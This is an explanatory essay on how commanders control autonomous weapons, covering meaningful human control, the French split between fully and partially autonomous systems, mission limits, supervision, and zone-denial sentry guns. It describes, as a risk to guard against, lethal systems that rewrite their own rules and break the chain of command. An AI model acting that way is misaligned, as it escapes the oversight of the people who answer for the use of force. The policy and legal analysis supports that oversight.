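# Command control over autonomous weapons: supervising training, taking back control and withdrawing autonomy

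## What it means to control an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person still switches it on and normally decides where it will operate and what sort of target it will look for, but its sensors and software pick out the particular target and start the attack. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), advice to the French armed forces minister, gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun on US warships that detects, classifies and fires on threats with no human decision for each engagement.

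Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because a human crew has very little time to respond to a missile flying at more than five times the speed of sound, or to a swarm of small drones. Machines can also watch a large area for longer than soldiers can, and work on contaminated ground. The difficulty is how to command them. The commander is the officer who orders or authorises the weapon's use and answers for it. An operator runs or watches the weapon under the commander's orders. If neither of them chooses the individual target, the commander has to control the weapon in some other way, and people disagree about how.

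Selecting a target and attacking it are the weapon's critical functions. Autonomy in other functions, such as navigating or holding altitude, does not raise the same problem. An aircraft that flies its own route but waits for a person to choose the target and order the shot is not an autonomous weapon. For this reason, Corman and Lavernhe (2026), in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans la flotte ?*, a paper on autonomous systems in naval forces, prefer "autonomy in a weapon system" to the usual "autonomous weapon system". Their wording makes readers ask which functions are autonomous. The Defence Ethics Committee objects to calling machines "autonomous" at all, since in philosophy the word means setting one's own rules. The committee points out that people always write the software's rules, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others.

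### Remote, supervised and unsupervised use

How much a human does during the mission varies widely. The crew of a remotely operated weapon such as the Reaper drone works from elsewhere over a data link and does what a crew on board would have done, including deciding whether to fire. In supervised use, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. In unsupervised use, nobody can intervene once the mission has begun.

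A weapon can pass from supervised to unsupervised use in the middle of a mission because its communications link fails. The French joint doctrine centre, whose definitions the committee reprints, allows for both deliberate radio silence, for stealth, and accidental loss of the link. If the link breaks by accident, the machine must keep strictly to the last instructions it received, which may tell it to return or to wait on standby.

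Different documents label these weapons differently. The French doctrine centre uses "supervised" only for systems whose operator decides the high-level tasks, including target designation and weapon engagement, so a weapon it calls supervised is not autonomous. Its "semi-autonomous" category includes some weapons that the International Committee of the Red Cross calls autonomous.

### What the law asks of the people who attack

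International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and it applies to every weapon. Three of its duties come up often in the debate over autonomous weapons.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive next to the military advantage they anticipate.
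- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three call for judgments about a particular situation, and some of those judgments are hard for anyone. The Defence Ethics Committee gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers resolve that case differently depending on context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from the surroundings, but programmers would have to settle it in advance.

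### "Meaningful human control"

The best-known term for the control people should keep over autonomous weapons is "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By May 2014 it was a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but it still had no agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre feared it would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase, or only shift the argument to what "meaningful" means.

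Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of meaningful human control. One treats it as a principle of design and use that helps armed forces obey existing law. The other, which they call maximalist, treats it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be unlawful. They challenge the maximalists to explain what problem would remain for the new rule to solve if a weapon can respect distinction and proportionality.

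The literature offers three possible reasons for keeping weapons under human control. First, if a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, perhaps nobody is accountable. Second, weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgment, so perhaps people ought to make it even if a machine could match their results. Third, a weapon that is lawful when it works may be dangerous when it fails, because a single fault could send it against many wrong targets. The third reason seems the most useful to a commander because it requires only the observation that software errors can repeat, not a settled view about machine morality.

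Any definition also has to fit weapons already in service. Horowitz and Scharre's test case is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have seconds to decide, knows the target only through sensors and processors, and leaves a computer to steer the missile. They count this as meaningful human control, and an air force could hardly say otherwise. If they are right, control cannot require seeing the target or guiding the weapon. Their standard has three requirements, which are mostly met before anyone fires: that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; that they know enough about the target, weapon and context to be sure the action is lawful; and that designers, testers and trainers have done what is needed for effective control.

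A year later Roff asked for more in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper written with Richard Moyes of Article 36. Its first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Its second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not have control in any substantive sense, so having a human somewhere in the sequence does not guarantee human control.

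From there Roff and Moyes set out what control needs:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They spread these over the weapon's whole life, from design and training, through the attack, to the inquiry afterwards. The commander is less able to foresee what will happen when the weapon is less predictable and operates in a more complex place, over a wider area and for longer.

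Intervention is the new element, and its requirements are loose. Roff and Moyes accept that another system or process may intervene when a system acts faster than any human can, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could therefore meet the condition. Whether that still counts as *human* control presumably depends on who designed the cut-off and who set its threshold.

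Roff and Moyes's most demanding claim is that humans must control each individual attack. The legal duty of precaution, they argue, falls on people attack by attack, at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgment. A general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They admit that nobody has fixed how big an "attack" can be. Lawyers generally accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. But if a commander could call the destruction of every tank in a province over a month a single attack, the requirement would be empty. Roff and Moyes want meaningful human control to prevent such a broad reading. That is a reasonable aim, but their standard depends on a limit that states have not yet set.

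Some states prefer the term "human judgment" to "human control", as in the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Control" suggests that a person directs the weapon throughout its use, which the pilot with the long-range missile does not do. "Judgment" refers to the decision to use force, and an officer can exercise it before launch, knowing the weapon and the area. But judgment is a weaker requirement, because an officer may judge carefully and still have no means of stopping the weapon when the situation changes.

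### The French line between full and partial autonomy

France has spelled out the commander's powers more directly than most countries. Its defence minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee about autonomous weapons in January 2020, and in April 2021 the committee responded by dividing them into two categories.

The committee uses the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) narrowly, for weapons whose programming lets them change their own rules of operation, particularly on engaging targets, beyond the framework set for them, and compute decisions to act without any assessment of the situation by human command. It distinguishes these from partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS), to which command assigns tasks such as identification, classification, interception and engagement after assessing the situation. Command sets conditions for these tasks and limits them in time and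 space, and a PALWS cannot alter those limits. A PALWS must also have safeguards against failure, against misuse, and against commanders ceasing to assess the situation and report, two duties the committee regards as essential.

The committee recommends that France refuse LAWS altogether, including their manufacture and export, and accept PALWS under conditions. Its opinion is independent advice, but according to the trade outlet ActuIA, the ministry condemned fully autonomous weapons in much the same terms, as systems able to change their rules for using lethal force beyond the initial framework.

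Much of the case against LAWS concerns command. The committee argues that a fully autonomous weapon would "break the chain of command". In French military usage, a commander who delegates gives a subordinate a clearly defined part of his own authority. A machine that rewrites its limits would be operating outside the authority delegated to it. Under the doctrine centre's definition, a fully autonomous system is subordinate to no one, so no one can control it or switch it off. The committee also sees a constitutional problem, because French law requires that the political authorities remain free to decide how to use the armed forces. It adds that there is no assurance such weapons would comply with IHL, and that they would offend military honour.

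An obvious complaint is that France has renounced only fully autonomous weapons, which nobody wanted. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the committee, calls this a legitimate concern in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. He replies that autonomy comes by degrees, that treating it as all or nothing had muddled the debate, and that naming PALWS does not make them legitimate, since they must still meet the committee's conditions. This is a fair reply, but it does not fully answer the complaint. He also describes full autonomy as militarily useless because it is unpredictable, and he counts loitering munitions (flying explosives that can wait over an area for a target) such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 as PALWS. By the ordinary definition, a PALWS that selects and attacks targets after launch is an autonomous weapon. The French refusal does not cover such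 weapons, so the limits on them depend almost entirely on the committee's conditions.

French sources also differ on where to draw the line. In a 2020 report, two members of parliament, Gouttefarde and Ganay, defined LAWS, without mentioning changing rules, as weapons that choose and engage a target on their own in a changing environment. EGE's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a student report, uses the same two French categories but separates them by whether human intervention is "sufficient", a term that is vague in the same way as "meaningful".

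The committee's line is less clear than its definitions suggest. The committee concedes that a PALWS may carry machine-learning software that can change its own rules, or another machine's, during a mission, and responds that the chain of command must prevail. It also does not rule out exceptional cases in which overriding the specifications would bring an operational advantage that a commander might accept. The same hardware could therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on how people used it on a given day.

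For that reason, the committee says the distinction must rest not only on proper human use but also on technical and organisational safeguards: devices, qualification and certification, or design features that prevent failure, misuse and the surrender of human prerogatives. This looks like the most important sentence in the opinion, because it gives engineers and testers part of the commander's control. The idea was already in circulation. *Autonomie et létalité en robotique militaire* (2018), a volume from the research centre of the French army's officer schools at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, grew partly out of a conference on legal and ethical norms "by design".

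A limit set by policy alone might also not last. Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l’automatisation du combat* notes that France at first bought drones but refused to arm them, then soon did so under the pressure of actual conflicts.

### The powers the committee reserves to command

Within the French scheme, command keeps these powers and duties over a PALWS:

- It sets a framework for every mission, covering the target, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. The machine may never operate without one or depart from it unless the chain of command intervenes.
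- It alone may change the targets of a mission in progress, or cancel the mission.
- In an emergency, someone must alert it, and it must explicitly approve any new framework.
- It must give approval before one PALWS passes another a mission that departs from the original framework.
- It must evaluate the consequences of every lethal action.

For cases where a human has to take control, the committee suggests constant communication, tracking of the machine's position, a device that aborts the manoeuvre, orders confirmed by two different routes, and self-destruction if the link is lost. It treats these as options to be matched to the weapon and its surroundings. It sees routine control as supervising high-level goals, with soldiers having enough information to follow the mission and predict what the system is about to do.

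Command may modify a mission, but an officer in the field cannot approve a new kind of use on the spot. A change in the weapon's field of employment (the range of uses for which it has qualified) must go through a regulated technical and operational process.

The committee says less about two other powers, supervising training and withdrawing autonomy. It wants machine learning kept off-line, outside missions, so that people retain control over the data and over changes to the system, and it wants clear conditions for any learning during a mission. Its guidelines give the commander no distinct role in supervising the training, although an officer who answers for a machine's learned behaviour has an obvious interest in how it learned. The abort device interrupts a manoeuvre or sends the machine home. Withdrawing the autonomy mode would instead stop the weapon from attacking without fresh human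 input, while leaving its sensors and navigation running. A commander who can grant that mode seems to need the power to end it.

### Four questions inside one word

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "control" to mean several things. It helps to ask separately who sets the weapon's limits, who shapes its software, who can intervene, and who is responsible for the result.

The captain of a ship with a defensive gun such as the Phalanx decides where and when to switch it on, but engineers and procurement officials settled years earlier what its software would treat as a threat. An operator may be able to stop the gun if there is time. The Defence Ethics Committee lists what investigators would want to know if the gun destroyed an aircraft that was not hostile: who decided to use the system in that environment, whether they knew of the possible error, whether the deployment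 followed doctrine, and whether the designers had documented the risk. These questions concern different people, and the captain may have had full power over the decision to activate the gun but none over how it told one aircraft from another.

Horowitz and Scharre's standard mostly concerns limits and software. Roff and Moyes insist that humans be able to intervene and that someone be accountable. The French committee addresses all four elements and is firmest on limits. A government that promises "human control" without specifying which of these it means can keep the promise by showing that an officer signed the launch order.

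## Setting the limits of a mission before launch

Signing a launch order gives an officer little control over an autonomous weapon unless the order also limits what the weapon may do. Suppose a commander wants to stop the enemy resupplying a town overnight. An infantry captain could work from that instruction alone and settle the details after looking at the road. For an autonomous weapon, someone has to write conditions before launch that its computer can check against its sensors, clock and position.

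Petraeus and Flanagan (2026), in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argue that a large part of a commander's job will be to specify which actions a weapon may take, which it may not, and what it should do in conditions nobody foresaw. This means setting target types, an area, a duration, a number of attacks, rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when its members may fire) and stopping conditions. An order can leave most of these open. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* gives a hypothetical example from a war between major powers in a place with no civilians, where a commander tells a machine only to identify and destroy targets in a defined area.

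### What each limit does

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a mission much like the one above, in which loitering munitions watch a main supply route for enemy convoys. The table shows limits a commander might set for it. The three-vehicle and fuel-tanker rules come from Deveraux, the 500-metre rule comes from Petraeus and Flanagan, and the other figures are illustrative.

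| Limit | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves to the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target types | Groups of three or more vehicles; fuel tankers | Attacks on a lone car or people on foot | Matching sensor readings to the target profile |
| Area | Ten kilometres of road | Attacks elsewhere, even on the same convoy | The place of each attack |
| Duration | 22:00 to 04:00 | Attacks after the operation has ended | The moment of each attack |
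| Number of attacks | Six single-use munitions | A seventh attack | Which targets, and in what order |
| Rules of engagement | Human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school | Unapproved attacks near those buildings | Measuring the distance, using a map people made earlier |
| Stopping conditions | Return or self-destruct after a fault | Carrying on with the fault | Detecting the fault |

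Target types are the hardest of these to get right. A target profile consists of things sensors can measure, such as heat, weight, speed, shape and radio emissions, whereas legal protection often depends on what people are doing. A house can be a military objective while soldiers are using it and stop being one when they leave, even though its shape stays the same. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues conclude that technical profiles alone are not an effective safeguard. They worry most about objects that both soldiers and civilians use, including some vehicles, and less about tanks.

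Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. It could go further and permit only easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, but he thinks this would make the weapons much less useful. He prefers a list of prohibitions, which leaves commanders room to judge. That is reasonable for a ministry's policy, because an officer will read it and add to it. It seems a poor way to program the weapon itself, because the software would allow attacks on any object nobody had thought to forbid, whereas a list of permitted targets would exclude such objects.

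The area a weapon searches and the length of its mission both affect how well a commander can foresee what it will do. The American Sense and Destroy Armor artillery shell released submunitions that searched an area about 150 metres across, and US forces destroyed nearly 50 vehicles with it in Iraq in 2003. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition could loiter and search far more widely, but the Pentagon never fielded it, even though it passed its tests. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, attributes this to fear of unintended attacks, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew.

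A cap on the number of attacks limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake, but it does not make any of the attacks lawful. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know the number and type of munitions a weapon can deliver in an attack. In their view, an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. The person who activates it therefore has to make the legal judgments before knowing what it will hit, which is possible only if the limits are tight.

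### Who may change the limits

The Defence Ethics Committee's guidelines G5 to G8 allow only command to set these limits. G6 requires a framework for every mission and adds that a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS) should never have the *capacity* to depart from it on its own. Engineers therefore have to ensure that the software cannot take the weapon outside the framework. Ordering it to stay over a road, for example, is not enough if the software can still direct it elsewhere.

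In G5, the committee leaves changes of target and cancellation to the chain of command because military leaders answer for the use of force under the authority of the president and the government. Presumably an operator who calls off an attack that has turned out to be unlawful, as the duty of precaution requires, acts for the chain of command, and a stopping condition that command wrote before launch counts as command's own decision. A strict reading of G5 might seem to prevent the operator from calling off the attack, but the committee also suggests abort devices, so it can hardly have meant to forbid their use.

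In G7, the rule for emergencies, the committee accepts that a weapon able to adapt quickly has a tactical advantage, but sees a risk that it will depart from doctrine. If the convoy turns onto a track outside the permitted area, the munitions are not allowed to follow until an officer approves a new framework. If jamming prevents the officer from replying, the convoy gets away. The rule would mean little if commanders were unwilling to accept this military disadvantage.

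G8 covers missions that one weapon passes to another, and it prevents such handovers from being used to get round the other three. Without it, a drone confined to the road could hand the convoy to a second drone and send that drone off the road in pursuit. But weapons may still task one another within the framework. A commander who writes one broad framework for fifty drones therefore allows them to pass targets among themselves across the whole area, and G8 then adds very little.

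### How a machine differs from a subordinate

Petraeus and Flanagan compare setting these limits to how commanders delegate to trusted subordinates, but they say software needs programmed fail-safes and much more rigorous planning in advance.

A sergeant with orders to stop all traffic on the road into a town can ask whether that includes ambulances. If news arrives that the town has surrendered, the sergeant will understand that the order no longer has a point, even though nobody has withdrawn it. The Defence Ethics Committee notes that French military regulations also forbid subordinates to carry out unlawful orders. A loitering munition cannot make these judgements, so unless someone anticipated the surrender and gave the software a way to detect it, the munition will attack the next group of vehicles that fits its target profile. That attack may be unlawful even if the munition followed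 its instructions exactly, because an attack on an object is lawful only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Human subordinates get tired and frightened, and the committee counts freedom from fatigue and stress among the benefits of a PALWS. A working munition will also keep to its ten kilometres of road more reliably than an excited drone crew might, but a commander can trust it much less than a crew to detect that its limits no longer make sense. Short missions partly solve this problem, because a weapon whose permission to attack expires after an hour will stop soon after its purpose has lapsed, even if nobody orders it to stop.

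Delegation also raises the question of which officer should set the limits. French forces follow the principle of subsidiarity, under which higher levels leave decisions to lower ones where they can. The committee sees a tension between this principle and supervision that is specific to PALWS, because higher levels will want more control over such technically complex weapons. It says command should continue to define the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context, as it does for existing weapons. This is sensible but largely leaves open which officer should decide. Setting good limits requires knowledge of both the road and the target-recognition software. A battalion commander probably knows the road best, but the people who understand the software may work several levels higher.

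### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux offers a more detailed answer for the US armed forces. He thinks the debate focuses too much on the last moments of a strike and too little on the decisions before launch. He argues that human oversight in those last moments is often less meaningful than its advocates suppose. He complains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers their development in much more detail than their use, and that the word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. The directive does require a weapon to complete its attacks within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. Deveraux proposes a framework with four pillars to fill the gap in guidance on use.

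- Certification: the people who plan missions or operate the weapons need specific training and a formal qualification, and one organisation in each service should own the doctrine.
- Authority: if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, the commander has exercised the human judgment that US policy requires.
- Restrictions: staffs work through a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, time without human contact, permitted targets in each phase, and the tactical reasons for using an autonomous weapon at all.
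- Accountability: units report and investigate unintended attacks, possibly through a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

He favours subsidiarity in deciding who may release these weapons. He warns that if only the defence secretary or a theatre commander could release them, a tactical tool would become a strategic one. He would let joint task forces or divisions release the most controversial systems, those that operate deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions release the rest.

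Deveraux then applies the pillars to three missions he invented, which assume considerable advances in technology. The missions therefore illustrate the framework more than they test it, but they still show its strengths and weaknesses.

The first is a coordinated attack deep in enemy territory, in which autonomous weapons search for command posts and long-range artillery. Planners confine the weapons to suspected enemy areas and to the operation's timetable. The target profile is difficult to define. Air-defence radars have distinctive signals, but for command posts Deveraux suggests tents with heavy radio emissions, which might also describe a field hospital or a relief agency's camp. He also concedes that many of the strikes would go unobserved. That undermines his accountability pillar, since nobody can investigate a mistake they never learn about, and it would fall short of the French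 requirement that command evaluate the consequences of every lethal action.

The framework works better for a "drone bubble", a swarm that protects troops or a valuable site by flying into enemy drones and aircraft. In the order, the commander sets the zone in which the swarm may fly and the times or phases when an operator may activate it. The operator supervises from a tablet, but the commander can release the operator from that duty if the unit comes under attack, which would end supervision just when the situation was most confused. Since the targets are mostly unmanned, the main danger is to friendly aircraft. Deveraux admits that telling friend from foe may be hard when the enemy uses electronic countermeasures.

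His last mission is an aerial minefield, an example of zone denial in which loitering munitions cover a piece of ground. The restrictions are useful here because the munitions attack only armoured or tracked vehicles, and the commander can switch the minefield off to let other traffic through, which is impossible with most buried mines. The supply-route mission, a variant of this one, is much less convincing. Aid agencies also send trucks in groups of three or more, and hospitals need fuel. The rule is safe only if someone has made sure that no civilians are using the road, which the munition's programming cannot ensure.

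### Autonomy from launch

Limits set before launch matter even more in Petraeus and Flanagan's account. Ukrainian operators already launch drones expecting jamming to cut the control link within minutes, after which the onboard software takes over. The next step, which Petraeus and Flanagan call "autonomy from launch", is a system that operates independently from the start of the mission. Unlike a cruise missile on a fixed path, it adapts to what it meets, coordinates with other machines and selects among the actions the commander has authorised. Humans watch its progress and can retask it or abort the mission while communications last.

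They expect whole formations of such systems, equivalent to a platoon or even a battalion, and think a force that waits for human approval before acting will lose to one that doesn't. So far, autonomy from launch exists only in an early form. Thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with millions that are remotely operated. In an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, reportedly the first offensive operation to use only unmanned systems, human pilots still controlled the machines and coordinated them over shared video.

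Petraeus and Flanagan would leave some decisions to humans throughout, including when to escalate and whether a strike serves its political purpose. But they also warn that if both sides' machines respond to each other automatically, the exchange could escalate within minutes without any commander intending it. That speed makes it difficult to leave these decisions to humans. A commander who wants to keep the decision to escalate would have to set mission limits that preserve it, for example by capping the number of attacks the weapons can make before they must wait for a human.

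When the essay appeared in March 2026, no major US command had the job of writing doctrine for autonomous formations. In May, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), the two warned that a planned $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare could be wasted without doctrine. The Pentagon has since begun to reorganise. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported plans for what would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still deciding what form it would take in December.

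### Whether advance limits are enough

Some writers hold that control exercised in advance is already full human control. A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the ICRC's position, stresses that people write the software, as does the French committee. The post argues that a commander deciding between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one is therefore choosing between a decision process that people defined earlier and a decision that a person makes live. On this view, meaningful control means taking whatever human or technical measures will keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent, which only sometimes requires a person to watch the weapon. Deveraux similarly argues that humans are always in control because they design the weapons, assign their missions and decide where to use them.

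This usefully corrects the idea that the machine takes over a decision from its operators, but it is true of every autonomous weapon. People wrote the software even for weapons that behave in ways nobody can predict, so a commander cannot use that fact to judge whether a particular weapon is under control. The programmer is also a different person from the commander and has never seen the road.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use. The law requires judgments about particular circumstances, but the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. To compensate for this uncertainty, they propose combining three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings, and supervision by people who can intervene.

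On the supply route, the limits on the weapon cannot stop it from mistaking an aid convoy for an army one. Barriers and warnings that keep civilians off the road would remove most of the danger, and an operator watching the video might then spot an aid truck that got through. When one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stronger. If the enemy is likely to jam the link, for instance, the commander needs a narrower target profile and a dependable fail-safe. The SIPRI and ICRC team tested fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with experts, and found no single combination of controls that suited every scenario.

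They make a narrow exception for weapons that attack only objects, which may not need supervision if the other controls make the user certain enough that protected people and property are not at risk. For weapons that target people, they think supervision, or even direct remote control, is likely to be necessary in every case, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment.

This position relies on supervision, which takes many people and may not work very well. The report cites a formula from the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely: Nh = Nv + Np + 1, or one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Fifty drones with one payload each would need 101 people, which would defeat much of the purpose of the swarm. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that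 supervision under realistic conditions turns into rubber-stamping.

If that is right, it weakens the case for requiring a supervisor everywhere, but advance limits are still not sufficient, so commanders who cannot count on supervision should use these weapons in fewer places. Petraeus and Flanagan's example of armoured vehicles moving through a defined corridor could qualify if the mission is short and the commander has good reason to believe that there are no civilians in the corridor. Deveraux's example of fuel tankers on a supply route could qualify only if someone had first closed the road.

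## Zone denial as a task given to a machine

Zone denial means keeping people, vehicles, ships or aircraft out of an area by threatening or using force against those that enter. Closing a road and attacking whatever still drives along it is one example. Zone denial is often the first lethal task people propose giving to a machine. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study of automated sentry weapons, observes that most commentators dislike the idea of a mobile machine that hunts for targets without geographical limits. Supporters of autonomous weapons tend to present a machine that guards a perimeter as defensive and limited, and therefore acceptable.

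The task is attractive partly because the area is fixed, so the commander can survey it, fence it and find out who normally passes through. The work is also dull, and the Defence Ethics Committee counts tedious jobs among those that suit a partially autonomous weapon (PALWS). It mentions the non-stop defence of bases against snipers, commandos and vehicles full of explosives.

Entering a closed zone can also give a guard reason to be suspicious, because the person has probably passed a fence and a notice. A Samsung engineer quoted by Brehm went much further when discussing a robotic sentry for the Korean border: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy."

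### Why presence in a zone is not enough

Closing an area does not change anyone's legal status, so a shepherd, a refugee or a fisherman whose engine has failed is still a civilian after entering it. The duty of distinction protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and in cases of doubt the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. Closing an area does make it more likely that the people inside are hostile, by an amount that depends on how well the closure works.

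Korea's Demilitarized Zone, the strip between North and South, has no inhabitants, and thousands of soldiers guard its edges, so advocates of sentry guns often cite it. Brehm notes that North Korean defectors have still occasionally crossed it, and that a South Korean civilian once did too. A defecting soldier may exactly match a target profile for enemy troops while trying to surrender.

Many places that sentry guns might protect, such as borders and power stations, are not battlefields. There, human rights law normally allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, which usually means the person poses an imminent threat to life. Brehm draws on European Court of Human Rights rulings about shootings along the buffer zone in Cyprus. These rulings indicate that authorities must assess each incident individually, even if the intruder ignored a warning, seemed to carry a weapon or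 wore an enemy uniform.

Brehm adds that replacing human guards with a machine removes a key justification for shooting, which was the danger to the guards. This argument is strong when the gun guards an empty fence, but much weaker when it protects a barracks from a truck bomb, because the people inside are still in danger.

### From detection to firing

Phalanx, the warship gun described earlier, denies attackers a small area of air and sea around a ship. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, describes such guns as a final defence, built to respond faster than people can. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers five kilometres in about 15 seconds.

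The gun's radar detects an object by sending out radio signals and picking up the reflections. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) sets out three checks that the software then uses to classify the object: whether it is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. None of these checks establishes who sent the object or why. Guns of this kind seldom carry the "friend or foe" equipment that exchanges radio signals with friendly aircraft, although crews generally update air defence systems during operations with the flight paths of civilian and friendly planes.

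A missile cannot respond to a warning, so the sequence goes straight to authorisation. Air defence systems can usually be set either to wait for an operator to approve each engagement or to fire by themselves under supervision. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally use the second setting because they are the last defence. According to the U.S. Navy, Phalanx also automatically assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

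These checks work well against missiles because very little civilian traffic flies straight at a warship at that speed. The current version can also engage helicopters, drones and small fast boats, which are much easier to confuse with civilian craft. Centurion, a related land-based gun, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders. The narrow target profile seems to protect civilians more than the boundary of the defended area does.

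The problem is harder for robotic sentry guns because their targets are people. The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM, uses ordinary and heat-sensing cameras that can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. It recognises people mainly by heat and movement, and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. It can reportedly sense explosives under someone's outer clothing, and the company has worked on software to recognise uniforms.

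The sentry gun can give a warning. According to StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, its loudspeaker carries 3,000 metres and its machine gun is effective to about 2,000. By day, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour would take 12 minutes to cover the 1,000 metres in between. At night, detection starts at 2,200 metres, so the same person would have less than two and a half minutes to hear the warning, understand it and turn round. Authorisation and firing come only after that, and both depend on an operator in the mode that customers reportedly use.

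| Step | Where a human can act with Phalanx | Where a human can act with the Super aEgis II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Deciding when and where to switch it on | Setting the perimeter that the sensors scan |
| Classification | Adjusting speed limits; supplying civilian flight paths | Studying the camera picture |
| Warning | Radioing boats and aircraft before they come close | Speaking to the person and watching the response |
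| Authorisation | Approving each engagement, or permitting automatic fire in advance | Entering a password to unlock the gun |
| Firing | Aborting, if there is time | Giving the command to fire; in supervised mode, aborting |

DODAAM originally designed the gun to carry out the whole sequence by itself. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company created three modes: human approval to fire, supervised use and unsupervised use. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing a 2015 BBC report, wrote that every user had chosen human approval, according to the company. DODAAM's engineers regarded the need for human intervention as temporary, according to the BBC report.

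Public information about the guns' locations is also poor. Brehm places the Super aEgis II in the Demilitarized Zone, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen say South Korea never fielded it there because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. They list Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as reported users, which use it to protect air bases and other sites. StrategyPage describes a distant operator handling several guns at once, so human approval does not guarantee that someone has been watching a particular stretch of fence.

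The US Marine Corps chose a newer American gun turret, the Bullfrog, to shoot down drones. The technology site TechSpot reports that the turret's software finds, identifies and tracks a target, but that it also needs an operator's approval to fire. In these examples, automatic fire is mainly for missiles that arrive within seconds, while a person approves each shot from the sentry guns. This division is sensible, but on the Super aEgis II it depends on a setting that the owner can change.

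### The comparison with mines

Militaries used mines to deny ground and water to an enemy long before robotic sentries existed. The Defence Ethics Committee does not count an underwater mine as a PALWS, because it is a simple mechanism with one main sensor and one reaction, but the US Defense Department's law of war manual calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons". A commander cannot recall an ordinary mine. It stays armed when the fighting moves on or a ceasefire begins, and nobody sees who is about to step on it. A sentry gun, by contrast, can warn people, and its operator can turn it off.

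But a sentry gun loses much of this advantage in fully automatic mode. If its target profile is any warm, moving object shaped like a person, it is hardly more selective than a mine that explodes under a certain weight.

In a European Court of Human Rights case about a mined zone of this kind, Turkish forces had laid mines around their station, fenced the area, put up signs and warned nearby villagers. But the mines lay on the village's grazing land, and a boy, Erkan Erol, lost a leg after following his sheep in. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect the security forces, but found the precautions clearly insufficient. Brehm infers that a state using a weapon with such a broad target profile must effectively keep out everyone who fits the profile but whom it may not lawfully kill. For an automatic sentry gun, that would mean keeping out every civilian.

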